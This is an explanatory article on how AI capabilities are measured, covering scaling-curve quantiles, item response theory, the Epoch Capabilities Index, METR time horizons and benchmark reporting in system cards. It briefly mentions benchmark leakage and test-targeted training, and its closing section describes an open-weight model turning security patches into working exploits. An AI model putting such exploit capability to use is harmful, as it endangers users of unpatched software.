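Quantile regression makes extreme quantiles easier to estimate by fitting one curve through many groups of models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how high scores reach for a given amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The paper combines about 5,000 existing results with more than 2,000 new ones, covering models released between 2022 and 2026. Most of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them). Developers typically made them by training a base model further, so many share the same base and the same compute.

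With *z* as the base-10 logarithm of the base model's compute, Zhang and colleagues describe the 98% quantile of the scores by an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

*q*(*z*) = *y*<sub>0</sub> + *L* / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* + β*z*)</sup>).

The curve rises from a floor of *y*<sub>0</sub> to a ceiling of *y*<sub>0</sub> + *L*, and β, which can't be negative, determines how quickly it rises. To make the curve follow a quantile instead of the average, they minimise a smoothed form of the pinball loss. If a model's score differs from the curve by *r*, its loss is

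max( 0.98*r*, −0.02*r* ).

A model 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the total, while a model 10 points below it adds 0.2. Raising the curve therefore reduces the total until about 49 models lie below it for each model above it.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each up to March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked how well it described the next. If the curve transfers perfectly, 98% of the new models score on or below it. The coverage error is the actual percentage minus 98%. The table also gives the estimated 98% quantile for models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

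| Benchmark | Subject | 98% quantile at 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Coverage in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | mixed reasoning | 70.0% | within 2% of target |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 56.3% | within 2% of target |
| MUSR | multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | within 2% of target |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | within 2% of target |
| IFEval | following instructions | 82.8% | some departure |
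| MATH Level 5 | hard competition maths | 53.9% | too many models above the curve at first |

An error within 2% is a loose standard for a curve meant to lie above 98% of models. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a curve that lies far too high has an error of exactly +2% and passes. A curve with 4% of the new models above it, twice the intended share, also passes. The pinball loss is a useful second check because it penalises curves that are too high as well as too low, and it also stayed stable on these four benchmarks. Knowing the compute gave a clear but modest improvement. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's coverage error on the following period was 2.2 percentage points, against 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

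On MATH Level 5, the compute curve moved up over time. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a separate model based on the number of parameters. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98% quantile on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, although that benchmark's compute curve was stable. The two MMLU-Pro results are compatible because developers can train a model of the same size on more text, which raises its compute.

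The improvement in maths could come from better training methods or from models having seen the test questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of such leakage on another maths test, the AIME 2025 competition, by checking whether models released after the competition scored higher on it than their results on an older test predicted. The 90 models showed a small increase that chance could explain (*p* = 0.15), so leakage remains possible but unproven. The result provides little evidence about leakage from MATH Level 5, whose questions were public before any of these models came out.

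Nearly all the newly evaluated models scored below the leaderboard curves, with MATH Level 5 again the main exception. If the new models came from the same population as the old ones, about 2% should have scored above each curve, so the old curves may be slightly too high for the new group. The evidence for frontier models is thinner. For proprietary models with known compute, the sigmoid matched a more flexible curve on GPQA, but Zhang and colleagues found no increase in scores with compute on two maths tests.

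### Why a quantile is steadier than a maximum

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to the 98% quantile of scores at each level of compute rather than to the best score, partly because the expected maximum rises with the number of models even if nothing else changes. Adding models also improves the precision of a quantile much faster than that of a maximum. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points, going from 100 to 1,000 models reduces the standard error of the 98% quantile from 4.3 points to 1.4, while the standard deviation of the top score falls only from 6.4 points to 5.3.

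The maximum also depends on a single model. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model whose name suggests its developer aimed for high benchmark scores, got 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best models built on the same base got 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues note that other developers usually reproduce a real advance, whereas an isolated result may come from leaked questions or training aimed at the test, but they don't claim to know the cause in this case.

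A single model with an unusually high score can distort even a high quantile when the group is small. The leaderboard data include only 25 models built on Llama 3.2 1B in the first quarter of 2025, so the 98% quantile for that group lies between the two highest scores. If those scores were 83% and 36%, the usual linear interpolation would put the quantile at about 60%. The fitted curve is more robust because it also uses models with similar amounts of compute, and because the pinball loss gives a model 50 points above the curve no more pull than a model five points above it.

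This robustness is a drawback for studying the frontier, because if one developer makes a real breakthrough, the 98% quantile will barely move until others catch up. A verified maximum is a better measure of what is possible, although a quantile better reflects what a competent developer can expect to achieve.

### Changes in the mix of models

The mix of models on a leaderboard can change quickly. Zhang and colleagues list how many models developers built on each base model, leaving out bases with fewer than ten in a period. Up to June 2024, 13 of the 436 listed models (3%) had bases with three billion parameters or fewer. In the last quarter of 2024, 181 of 786 (23%) did, after developers had adopted new small versions of Llama and Qwen.

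Suppose that small models average 20% on some benchmark and larger ones 40%, in both periods. If small models rise from 3% of the total to 23%, the overall average falls from 39.4% to 35.4%, even though neither group's average has changed. If both groups had improved by three points, the overall average would still have fallen, to 38.4%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

To separate the two effects, let *w* be a group's share of the models and *m* its mean score. The change in the overall mean is

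Σ *w*<sub>old</sub> (*m*<sub>new</sub> − *m*<sub>old</sub>) + Σ (*w*<sub>new</sub> − *w*<sub>old</sub>) *m*<sub>new</sub>,

with both sums running over the groups. The first sum is the improvement at a fixed mix, here three points, and the second is the effect of the changed mix, here minus four. The split requires models of every size in both periods, and it depends somewhat on which period's shares the evaluator holds fixed.

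A changed mix of models can also make progress look faster. Suppose the two weakest older models in the invented example were small, but only the weakest newer one was. The average score then rose from 30% to 50% for small models and from 68.3% to 70% for large ones. With the older mix of two small models and three large ones, the overall mean would rise from 53% to 62%. The other four points of the 13-point increase come from the newer generation's larger share of large models.

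In principle, adding small models doesn't change the 98% quantile at higher levels of compute, since they use less compute and belong to another part of the curve. But the mix of models at a given level of compute can still change. In the first quarter of 2025, 197 of the leaderboard models were built on Llama 3 8B, and each of these near-copies counts as a separate observation in the fit. If developers release many quick variants of one base model, the estimated quantile at that level of compute may shift towards those variants' scores even if the best training methods haven't changed.

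## Capability scales without an upper limit

Benchmark scores have to level off because no model can score more than 100%. To follow progress across many generations, researchers therefore estimate each model's latent ability, which has no maximum, from its results on many items or benchmarks. They can then compare models that were not given the same test. But the distance between two ability estimates depends partly on the formula used to calculate them, which affects any claim about how fast AI is improving.

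### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b* on the same scale. The probability that the model solves the item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>),

where the slope *a* controls how quickly success becomes more likely as ability rises. In log-odds the formula is a straight line, *a*(θ − *b*). A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model two units above it 88%. With a slope of 2, one unit is enough for 88%. When all items share one slope, statisticians call this the Rasch model.

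A model that solves half of a set of hard items gets a higher ability estimate than one that solves half of a set of easy items. The same principle can link tests taken by different models. In this invented example, neither test covers all three generations.

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 30% | not tested |
| Middle model | 80% | 20% |
| Newest model | not tested | 70% |

If both tests have a slope of 1, the log-odds of a score equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. On test X, the log-odds rise from −0.85 for the oldest model to 1.39 for the middle one, a gain of 2.23 units in ability. On test Y, they rise from −1.39 for the middle model to 0.85 for the newest, another 2.23 units, so the newest model is about 4.47 units above the oldest. The middle model's log-odds are 2.77 lower on Y than on X, so Y is 2.77 units harder. By the same formula, the newest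 model would score about 97% on X and the oldest about 3% on Y.

The link depends entirely on the middle model. If its training data had included some of X's questions and it would otherwise have scored 70%, the gap between the oldest and newest models would be only 3.93 units. The gaps also depend on each test's slope. If Y's slope were 2, the newest model would lead the middle one by 1.12 units instead of 2.23. Detecting such a difference in slope requires at least two shared models, because the same gap in ability between them produces a larger gap in log-odds on one test than on the other.

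### Why a perfect score has no finite ability

Suppose a model solves ten out of ten items, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1. The chance of that result would be 28% if the model's ability were 2, 83% if it were 4, and 98% if it were 6. The chance keeps rising with ability, so the best-fitting estimate is infinite. The data support only a lower limit of about 1.05, below which a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance. Similarly, the best-fitting estimate for a score of zero is negative infinity, and the data support only an upper limit.

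The usual remedy for perfect scores is to add an assumption. A statistician can penalise extreme ability estimates, start from a prior distribution that makes them unlikely, or lower perfect scores slightly. Changing 100% to 99.9% gives log-odds of 6.9, while changing it to 99.99% gives 9.2, and there is no basis in the model's answers for choosing between them. A better remedy is to add items hard enough for the model to fail. Although the formula for a capability scale has no upper limit, the range it can measure in practice depends on the hardest items available.

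### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible combinations. Models with three or fewer benchmark results were left out. The fitting program looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values.

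The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you halve them all and double the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

Using whole benchmarks lets the method include many results without published item-level data. But it also makes the weights somewhat arbitrary, because a benchmark split into two similar halves and entered as both would count about twice as much. The curve runs from 0 to 100%, although guessing raises the floor of some benchmarks and faulty items lower the ceiling of others. The newest benchmarks have few high scores, so their difficulty is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates it.

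Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI changed the statistical method in 2026, and Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new version produces a probability distribution for each capability. It changes scores of 0% to 0.1% and scores of 100% to 99.9%. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which excludes models whose results are nearly all perfect or nearly all zero.

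The slopes show how differently benchmarks respond to the same progress. ARC-AGI (a set of puzzles also called ARC-AGI-1) and WeirdML, a machine-learning test, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise in score takes about 35 points.

The table lists some of the models that set records on the index. Values up to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's table of the frontier trend. The GPT-6 Astra value comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the latest value comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

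| Model | Date | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | not given |
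| Claude Fable 5.2 | reported November 2026 | 174 | not given |

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The eight-point rise from Astra to Fable 5.2 took about two months; at 14 points a year, the rise would have been two or three points. Epoch refits the whole scale when new data arrive and has changed its method, so values from different editions of the index may not be fully comparable.

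Some positions on the index are much less certain than others. GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide, while o1's is less than three. The two fixed models have no interval because the other models' positions are measured relative to them. An analyst can also use the Bayesian fit to compare two models directly, by counting how often one ranks above the other across the sets of values that fit the data.

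### Has the spread between models shrunk?

An index without a ceiling can help show whether models have really become more alike. The next table compares all the models in Epoch AI's data with release dates in the second quarter of 2025 or 2026.

| | April to June 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 21 | 24 |
| Lowest | 130.5 | 142.4 |
| Median | 140.8 | 150.7 |
| Mean | 139.9 | 150.9 |
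| Highest | 147.5 | 162.5 |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The median score rose by about 10 points and the highest by 15, so the gap between them widened from about 7 points to 12. The standard deviation grew slightly. This growth is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the shrinking variation that Gould found in baseball.

Epoch chooses which models to include and focuses on those that could be near the frontier, so these groups don't represent all released models. They also include related versions from the same developers. The comparison can't rule out convergence among all AI models, but it is better evidence about the models included than scores that bunch up below a benchmark's ceiling.

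### When a benchmark curve flattens

We can use the logistic formula to test whether a flattening benchmark curve means that progress is slowing, as commentators often infer. Suppose the frontier gains exactly 14 index points every year, and a benchmark has ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope.

| Year | Index | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 1% | |
| 1 | 136 | 12% | +11 |
| 2 | 150 | 72% | +60 |
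| 3 | 164 | 98% | +26 |
| 4 | 178 | 99.9% | +2 |

The chart of scores would show a sudden acceleration in the second year and almost no growth in the fourth, even though ability rises at the same rate throughout. With a slope of 0.21, one extra index point adds about 5.3 percentage points to a score of 50%, 1.9 to a score of 90% and 0.2 to a score of 99%. Scores that flatten near 100% are therefore not evidence that ability is rising more slowly.

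Two benchmarks can also be on different parts of their curves at the same time. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, has an index of 142 in Epoch AI's data. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style maths problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. If later models gained ability steadily, scores on OTIS Mock AIME would soon begin to level off while FrontierMath scores were still rising at an increasing rate. Someone who looked at only one chart could conclude that progress was slowing or accelerating, depending on the chart.

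A curve that flattens far below the ceiling is stronger evidence of a general slowdown. If scores went from 40% to 55% in one year and from 55% to 60% in the next, the yearly gain in log-odds would fall from 0.61 to 0.20, and a ceiling of 100% couldn't explain the drop. But progress might have slowed only in that subject, or faulty items might have lowered the effective ceiling to near 60%. An evaluator could check for the same slowdown on other benchmarks that are still in the steep part of their curves.

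The formula also predicts that the spread of scores will narrow as models improve, even if their abilities do not converge. On the ARC-AGI curve, the models from the second quarter of 2026 would score between about 35 and 97%. If each gained another 14 index points, they would score between 91 and 99.9%.

### A scale for measuring prices

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) needed a capability scale to measure how fast the price of AI falls at a given quality. The price of an existing model is a poor measure of this, because improvements mostly come from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass. Zhu therefore estimated the ability of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks and compared it with their posted prices.

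The formula resembles Epoch's, but it treats the log-odds of each score as the quantity to be explained:

ln( *s* / (1 − *s*) ) = *a*(θ − *d*) + error.

Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. Zhu's use of log-odds gives scores near 0 or 100% more influence. Ho and colleagues minimised errors in percentage points, so predicting 98% for a model that scored 99% was nearly perfect. In log-odds, that error is as large as predicting 50% for a model that scored 67%. Zhu moves scores of exactly 0 or 100% inward by 0.1 percentage points, and halving that adjustment barely changed the estimated price trend.

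Zhu also links generations differently, first fitting ten anchor benchmarks and then holding their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. An anchor needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, and its later scores had to be spread out enough to distinguish recent models. Fixing the anchors stops new benchmarks with little data from distorting the comparison between old and new models, but any fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

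Zhu tested for such faults by checking whether a benchmark worked differently for models released in different years, after controlling for ability. Six of the nine anchors that could be tested this way worked differently across years. Leaked questions would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

Removing the six anchors hardly changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new abilities. But the estimated fall in prices at constant quality went from about 59% a year to 32%. The average ability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations on both scales, but the spacing between individual models changed. A difference of one standard deviation in ability now went with only about half as large a difference in price. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for uncertainty in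 each ability, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

A high rank correlation therefore only weakly supports claims about distances, such as "the latest model improved twice as much as the one before". Zhu's ability estimates also have a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models, but according to the paper, almost any competent measure would pass this check. A stricter check compared the scale with abilities estimated from individual questions on five benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, and for chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

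Ability estimates were less certain for the weakest models than for the strongest, although saturated tests might be expected to make the frontier hardest to measure. The typical standard error of an ability was 0.187 standard deviations among the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 among the strongest. Evaluators test leading models on more benchmarks, so the weaker models in a generation often have the least certain place on the scale.

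### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time the model takes doesn't count.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the current set of 228 tasks, most of them related to software. METR timed software engineers on each task, typically in about four attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate instead. It then fitted a logistic regression for each model,

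log-odds of success = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(*t*),

where *t* is the human time in minutes. Setting the log-odds to zero gives a 50% horizon of 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes. If α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same model would have an 80% horizon of only about 52 minutes. The regression is a form of item response theory in which the logarithm of human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty.

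METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress, so the correction matters when comparing neighbouring models but hardly affects the long-term trend.

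A larger difficulty is that the tasks are now too short for the models. The longest take people about 30 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A hypothetical estimate shows why, with a slope β of 0.6 and ten tasks that take people 16 hours each. The regression would convert different numbers of successes on those tasks into very different horizons.

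| Tasks solved out of ten | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 43 hours |
| 8 | 79 hours |
| 9 | 203 hours |
| 10 | no finite estimate |

Raising the number of successes from eight to nine adds more than a hundred hours to the estimate. The real regression also uses shorter tasks, but a strong model solves most of them, so they provide little information about the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%.

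METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the model, and METR does not consider them robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. That range is too wide for a precise comparison between Sol and its predecessor. The lowest estimate is even below the 16 hours or more that METR had reported for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

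### Equal multiples of task length

METR's charts use a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Treating both tenfold steps as equal improvements is reasonable only if a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) in the regression with a flexible curve *f*, which could bend but not fall:

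log-odds of success = α − β *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*).

The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat stretch are about equally hard for AI, even when one takes people ten times as long as another. A model that can solve half the 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to solve half the 30-minute ones.

Suppose β is 0.6. Where difficulty rises steadily, a tenfold longer horizon needs a gain of 2.0 in log-odds, enough to raise the success rate on a given task from 50% to 88%. If difficulty rose only a fifth as fast in the flat stretch, the same tenfold increase would need a gain of 0.4, enough to raise the success rate from 50% to 60%. Both gains would move the points on METR's chart by the same distance.

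The researchers also fitted a fuller statistical model that gives every task its own difficulty and allows related tasks to resemble each other. It accounts for agreement between repeated runs, because in 83% of cases an AI model either succeeded every time or failed every time on a task, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

To check whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, left out one group at a time and predicted its results. Both of their statistical models did better than a straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the difference could be due to chance. The flat stretch therefore looks real, but it mainly affects how we interpret progress around the time of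 GPT-4, since the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability α on a suitable scale instead of converting it into minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's published chart, with an *R*² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to general ability on these tasks than to the length of task a model can do. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, and their estimates do not use release dates. However, they warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks that take people weeks. If it levelled off again there, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in horizons.

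### The missing unit of capability

Length and time have units that don't depend on the sample being measured, but capability has none. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics object that nothing in the scores requires this. If *C* is a model's capability and *D* a benchmark's difficulty, define *K* = e<sup>*C*</sup> and *H* = e<sup>*D*</sup>. The formula for the expected score becomes

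score = *K*<sup>α</sup> / (*K*<sup>α</sup> + *H*<sup>α</sup>),

and every prediction stays the same. On their original scale, Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by a steady 0.55 units a year. Measured by *K*, it grew by 73% a year. Their conversion of capability into METR's time horizons, exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), turns the same trend into growth of 7.6 times a year. The benchmark scores can't show which description is right, so the question whether AI progress is linear or exponential has no answer until someone chooses a scale.

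The choice of scale also affects claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year in April 2024. Someone could roughly double all distances below the frontier's April 2024 level and reshape the benchmark curves to match. The new scale would fit the scores equally well and show no acceleration.

One can reply that the bent scale is arbitrary in a way the logistic one isn't. On Epoch's index, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML, wherever on the scale the gain starts. Equal distances therefore have a definite meaning, and fitting many benchmarks with simple curves is a good reason to prefer a scale. But that meaning is limited to odds on existing benchmarks, and a scientist or an employer may care about something that rises much faster or more slowly than those odds.

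Supporters can also cite agreement between two measures, which is useful but not independent confirmation. METR's data suggested that the doubling time of horizons fell from seven months to four in 2024, an acceleration of 1.75 times, close to the 1.95 times in Ho and colleagues' data. The capability estimates also correlate strongly with the logarithms of the horizons (*R*² = 0.85). But any two measures that rise over time will correlate, and researchers build benchmarks around the tasks that current models are beginning to manage. If the 2024 tests happened to suit the new reasoning models, both measures could show the same acceleration. The paper's detection method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated histories that had none.

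Some comparisons avoid the problem because they need only the order of the models. In Epoch's table, GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, scores 126.9, just above the original GPT-4 of March 2023. If that order is right, a small model took 16 months to catch up, and stretching the scale would not change that figure. The intervals for the two scores overlap heavily, so the true delay could have been shorter or longer. Such comparisons measure how quickly other models reach a known level, but not how far a new leader has moved beyond all earlier models.

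Computing power also has a natural unit. Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from no improvement to a factor of 50. That estimate assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. When they instead looked for later models that reached a similar level with less compute, the yearly reduction ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, with a median of about 10. The data are too thin for a precise estimate.

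In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's horizons suggest. He writes that OpenAI's own horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company is a short record. The two trends can also both be accurate, because messy work differs from tasks that a program can grade. A growth rate in hours therefore applies only to the set of tasks it was measured on.

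### What one number leaves out

Every scale described so far gives each model a single ability score. This works well for many purposes. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average *R*² of 0.81, but the remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models tended to exceed their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs.

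Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which models differ most, then the combination that explains the most remaining variation. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation in his data, which were nearly the same as theirs. One component corresponds roughly to general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and maths, a profile common among Claude models.

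Two models can therefore have the same general capability but very different strengths, and an index with more coding tests would give a higher score to the one that is better at coding. Epoch now publishes separate indices for maths and software engineering on the same scale as the general one. A maths value of 170 means that a model does as well on maths benchmarks as the formula predicts for a model with a general index of 170.

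| | General | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |

Lee also gives Astra a maths value of 170, a record when the model came out. When the lead on the general index passed from Fable 5.1 to Astra, the top score rose by two points, but Astra scored three points lower than Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index.

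## What reports on frontier models can and cannot show

Epoch AI publishes separate indices, so readers can see that the overall leader isn't the best at software engineering. Many reports on frontier models give less detail, which limits the questions readers can answer from them.

### How reports present scores

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports average scores for some tests and maximum scores for others. An average describes what a user can expect from a typical attempt, while a maximum is closer to the most the model can do. In the chapter on general capabilities, most scores are averages over five runs of the released model at maximum reasoning effort. For automated tests of dangerous biological knowledge, Anthropic reports the highest score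 from any snapshot (a version of the model saved during training), including some snapshots that had no safety training. It ran each automated test of autonomous research 30 times and usually reports the best run.

The table gives seven of the 11 rows in Anthropic's summary of general capabilities.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | 68.8% | +31.2 |
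| OSWorld-Verified | 66.3% | 72.7% | +6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.8% | 65.4% | +5.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.0% | 91.3% | +4.3 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 98.2% | 99.3% | +1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 80.8% | −0.1 |
| MCP-Atlas | 62.3% | 59.5% | −2.8 |

Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor in nine of the 11 rows, and its average gain across all 11 was 5.1 points. More than half of that average comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and the median gain was only 3.3 points.

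The summary has no error margins. Anthropic ran each of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks 15 times, but chance in the choice of tasks still gives Opus 4.6's score of 65.4% a standard error of up to 5 points. The summary also lists 64.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Anthropic obtained with OpenAI's own scaffold. GPT-5.2 scored 57.5% with the scaffold that Anthropic used for Claude, so Opus 4.6 leads by either 0.7 or 7.9 points, depending on which scaffold GPT-5.2 used.

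The decline on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, depends on the reasoning setting. Anthropic reports in a footnote that Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort, one step below the maximum. That is slightly above Opus 4.5's score, so reporting the best setting instead of maximum effort would have shown a small rise.

A report can give a fuller account of scores with just a few counts. In OpenRCA, a model must find the causes of 335 software failures. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 fully solved 117 cases, up from 90, and scored zero on 136, down from 163. The number with partial scores stayed at 82, so complete successes rose by the same amount that complete failures fell.

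Comparisons between countries often show only the best score in each group. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) uses this format for published results up to August 2026.

| Benchmark | Best frontier model | Best model of comparable size | Best Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | not reported | not reported | 90.6 |
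| MATH-500 | not reported | not reported | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6 | not reported | 81.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 87.2 | 78.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 46.0 | 11.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2 | not reported | not reported |

The frontier column combines the best results of different models, while every Indian score comes from one model, Sarvam-105B. The strongest Indian results, on MMLU and MATH-500, have no frontier scores for comparison because frontier developers have stopped reporting these saturated benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain warn that a missing score doesn't mean a model lacks the ability. A developer may not have run the test, or may have kept the result private. Most of the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports had published no results in the areas surveyed.

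Epoch AI publishes a longer list, with a separate score for each model and often several settings per model. A reader can use its GPQA Diamond results to compare models released in the second quarter of 2024 with those released in the second quarter of 2025, taking each model's best setting.

| | April to June 2024 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 17 | 18 |
| Lowest | 15% | 48% |
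| Median | 37% | 69% |
| Highest | 54% | 85% |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 points | 10.8 points |

The lowest, median and highest scores all rose by 31 to 33 points. The weakest model of 2025 would have come third in 2024. A chart of record scores would have shown the rise from 54% to 85%, but not that ordinary models improved about as much. Even this list includes Claude Sonnet 4 four times, with scores from 67% to 79%, and does not identify the setting behind each score.

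Error bars can mislead readers who don't check their definition. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses bars of one standard error in its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. If two such bars are equally long and just touch, the scores differ by 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports a different kind of spread, the gap in Arena ratings across the top four models. This gap describes competition among the leaders but not the rest of the field.

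### Why the best result matters for misuse

The top of the distribution is the right place to look for dangerous abilities. Even if other models score low on average, someone who wants to break into a computer network can choose the most capable model available, the best scaffold, and as many attempts as the budget allows.

Developers therefore compare a new model with the most capable existing one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison is reassuring only if the stronger model is at least as widely available. If only a few selected customers can use the stronger model, a weaker one with millions of users can still add risk.

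One success is enough for attackers who can tell when an attempt has worked. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Epoch AI's research page on downloadable models, *Open-weight models*, gives an example from October 2026. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 per release. The cost per success matters more to an attacker than the average success rate.

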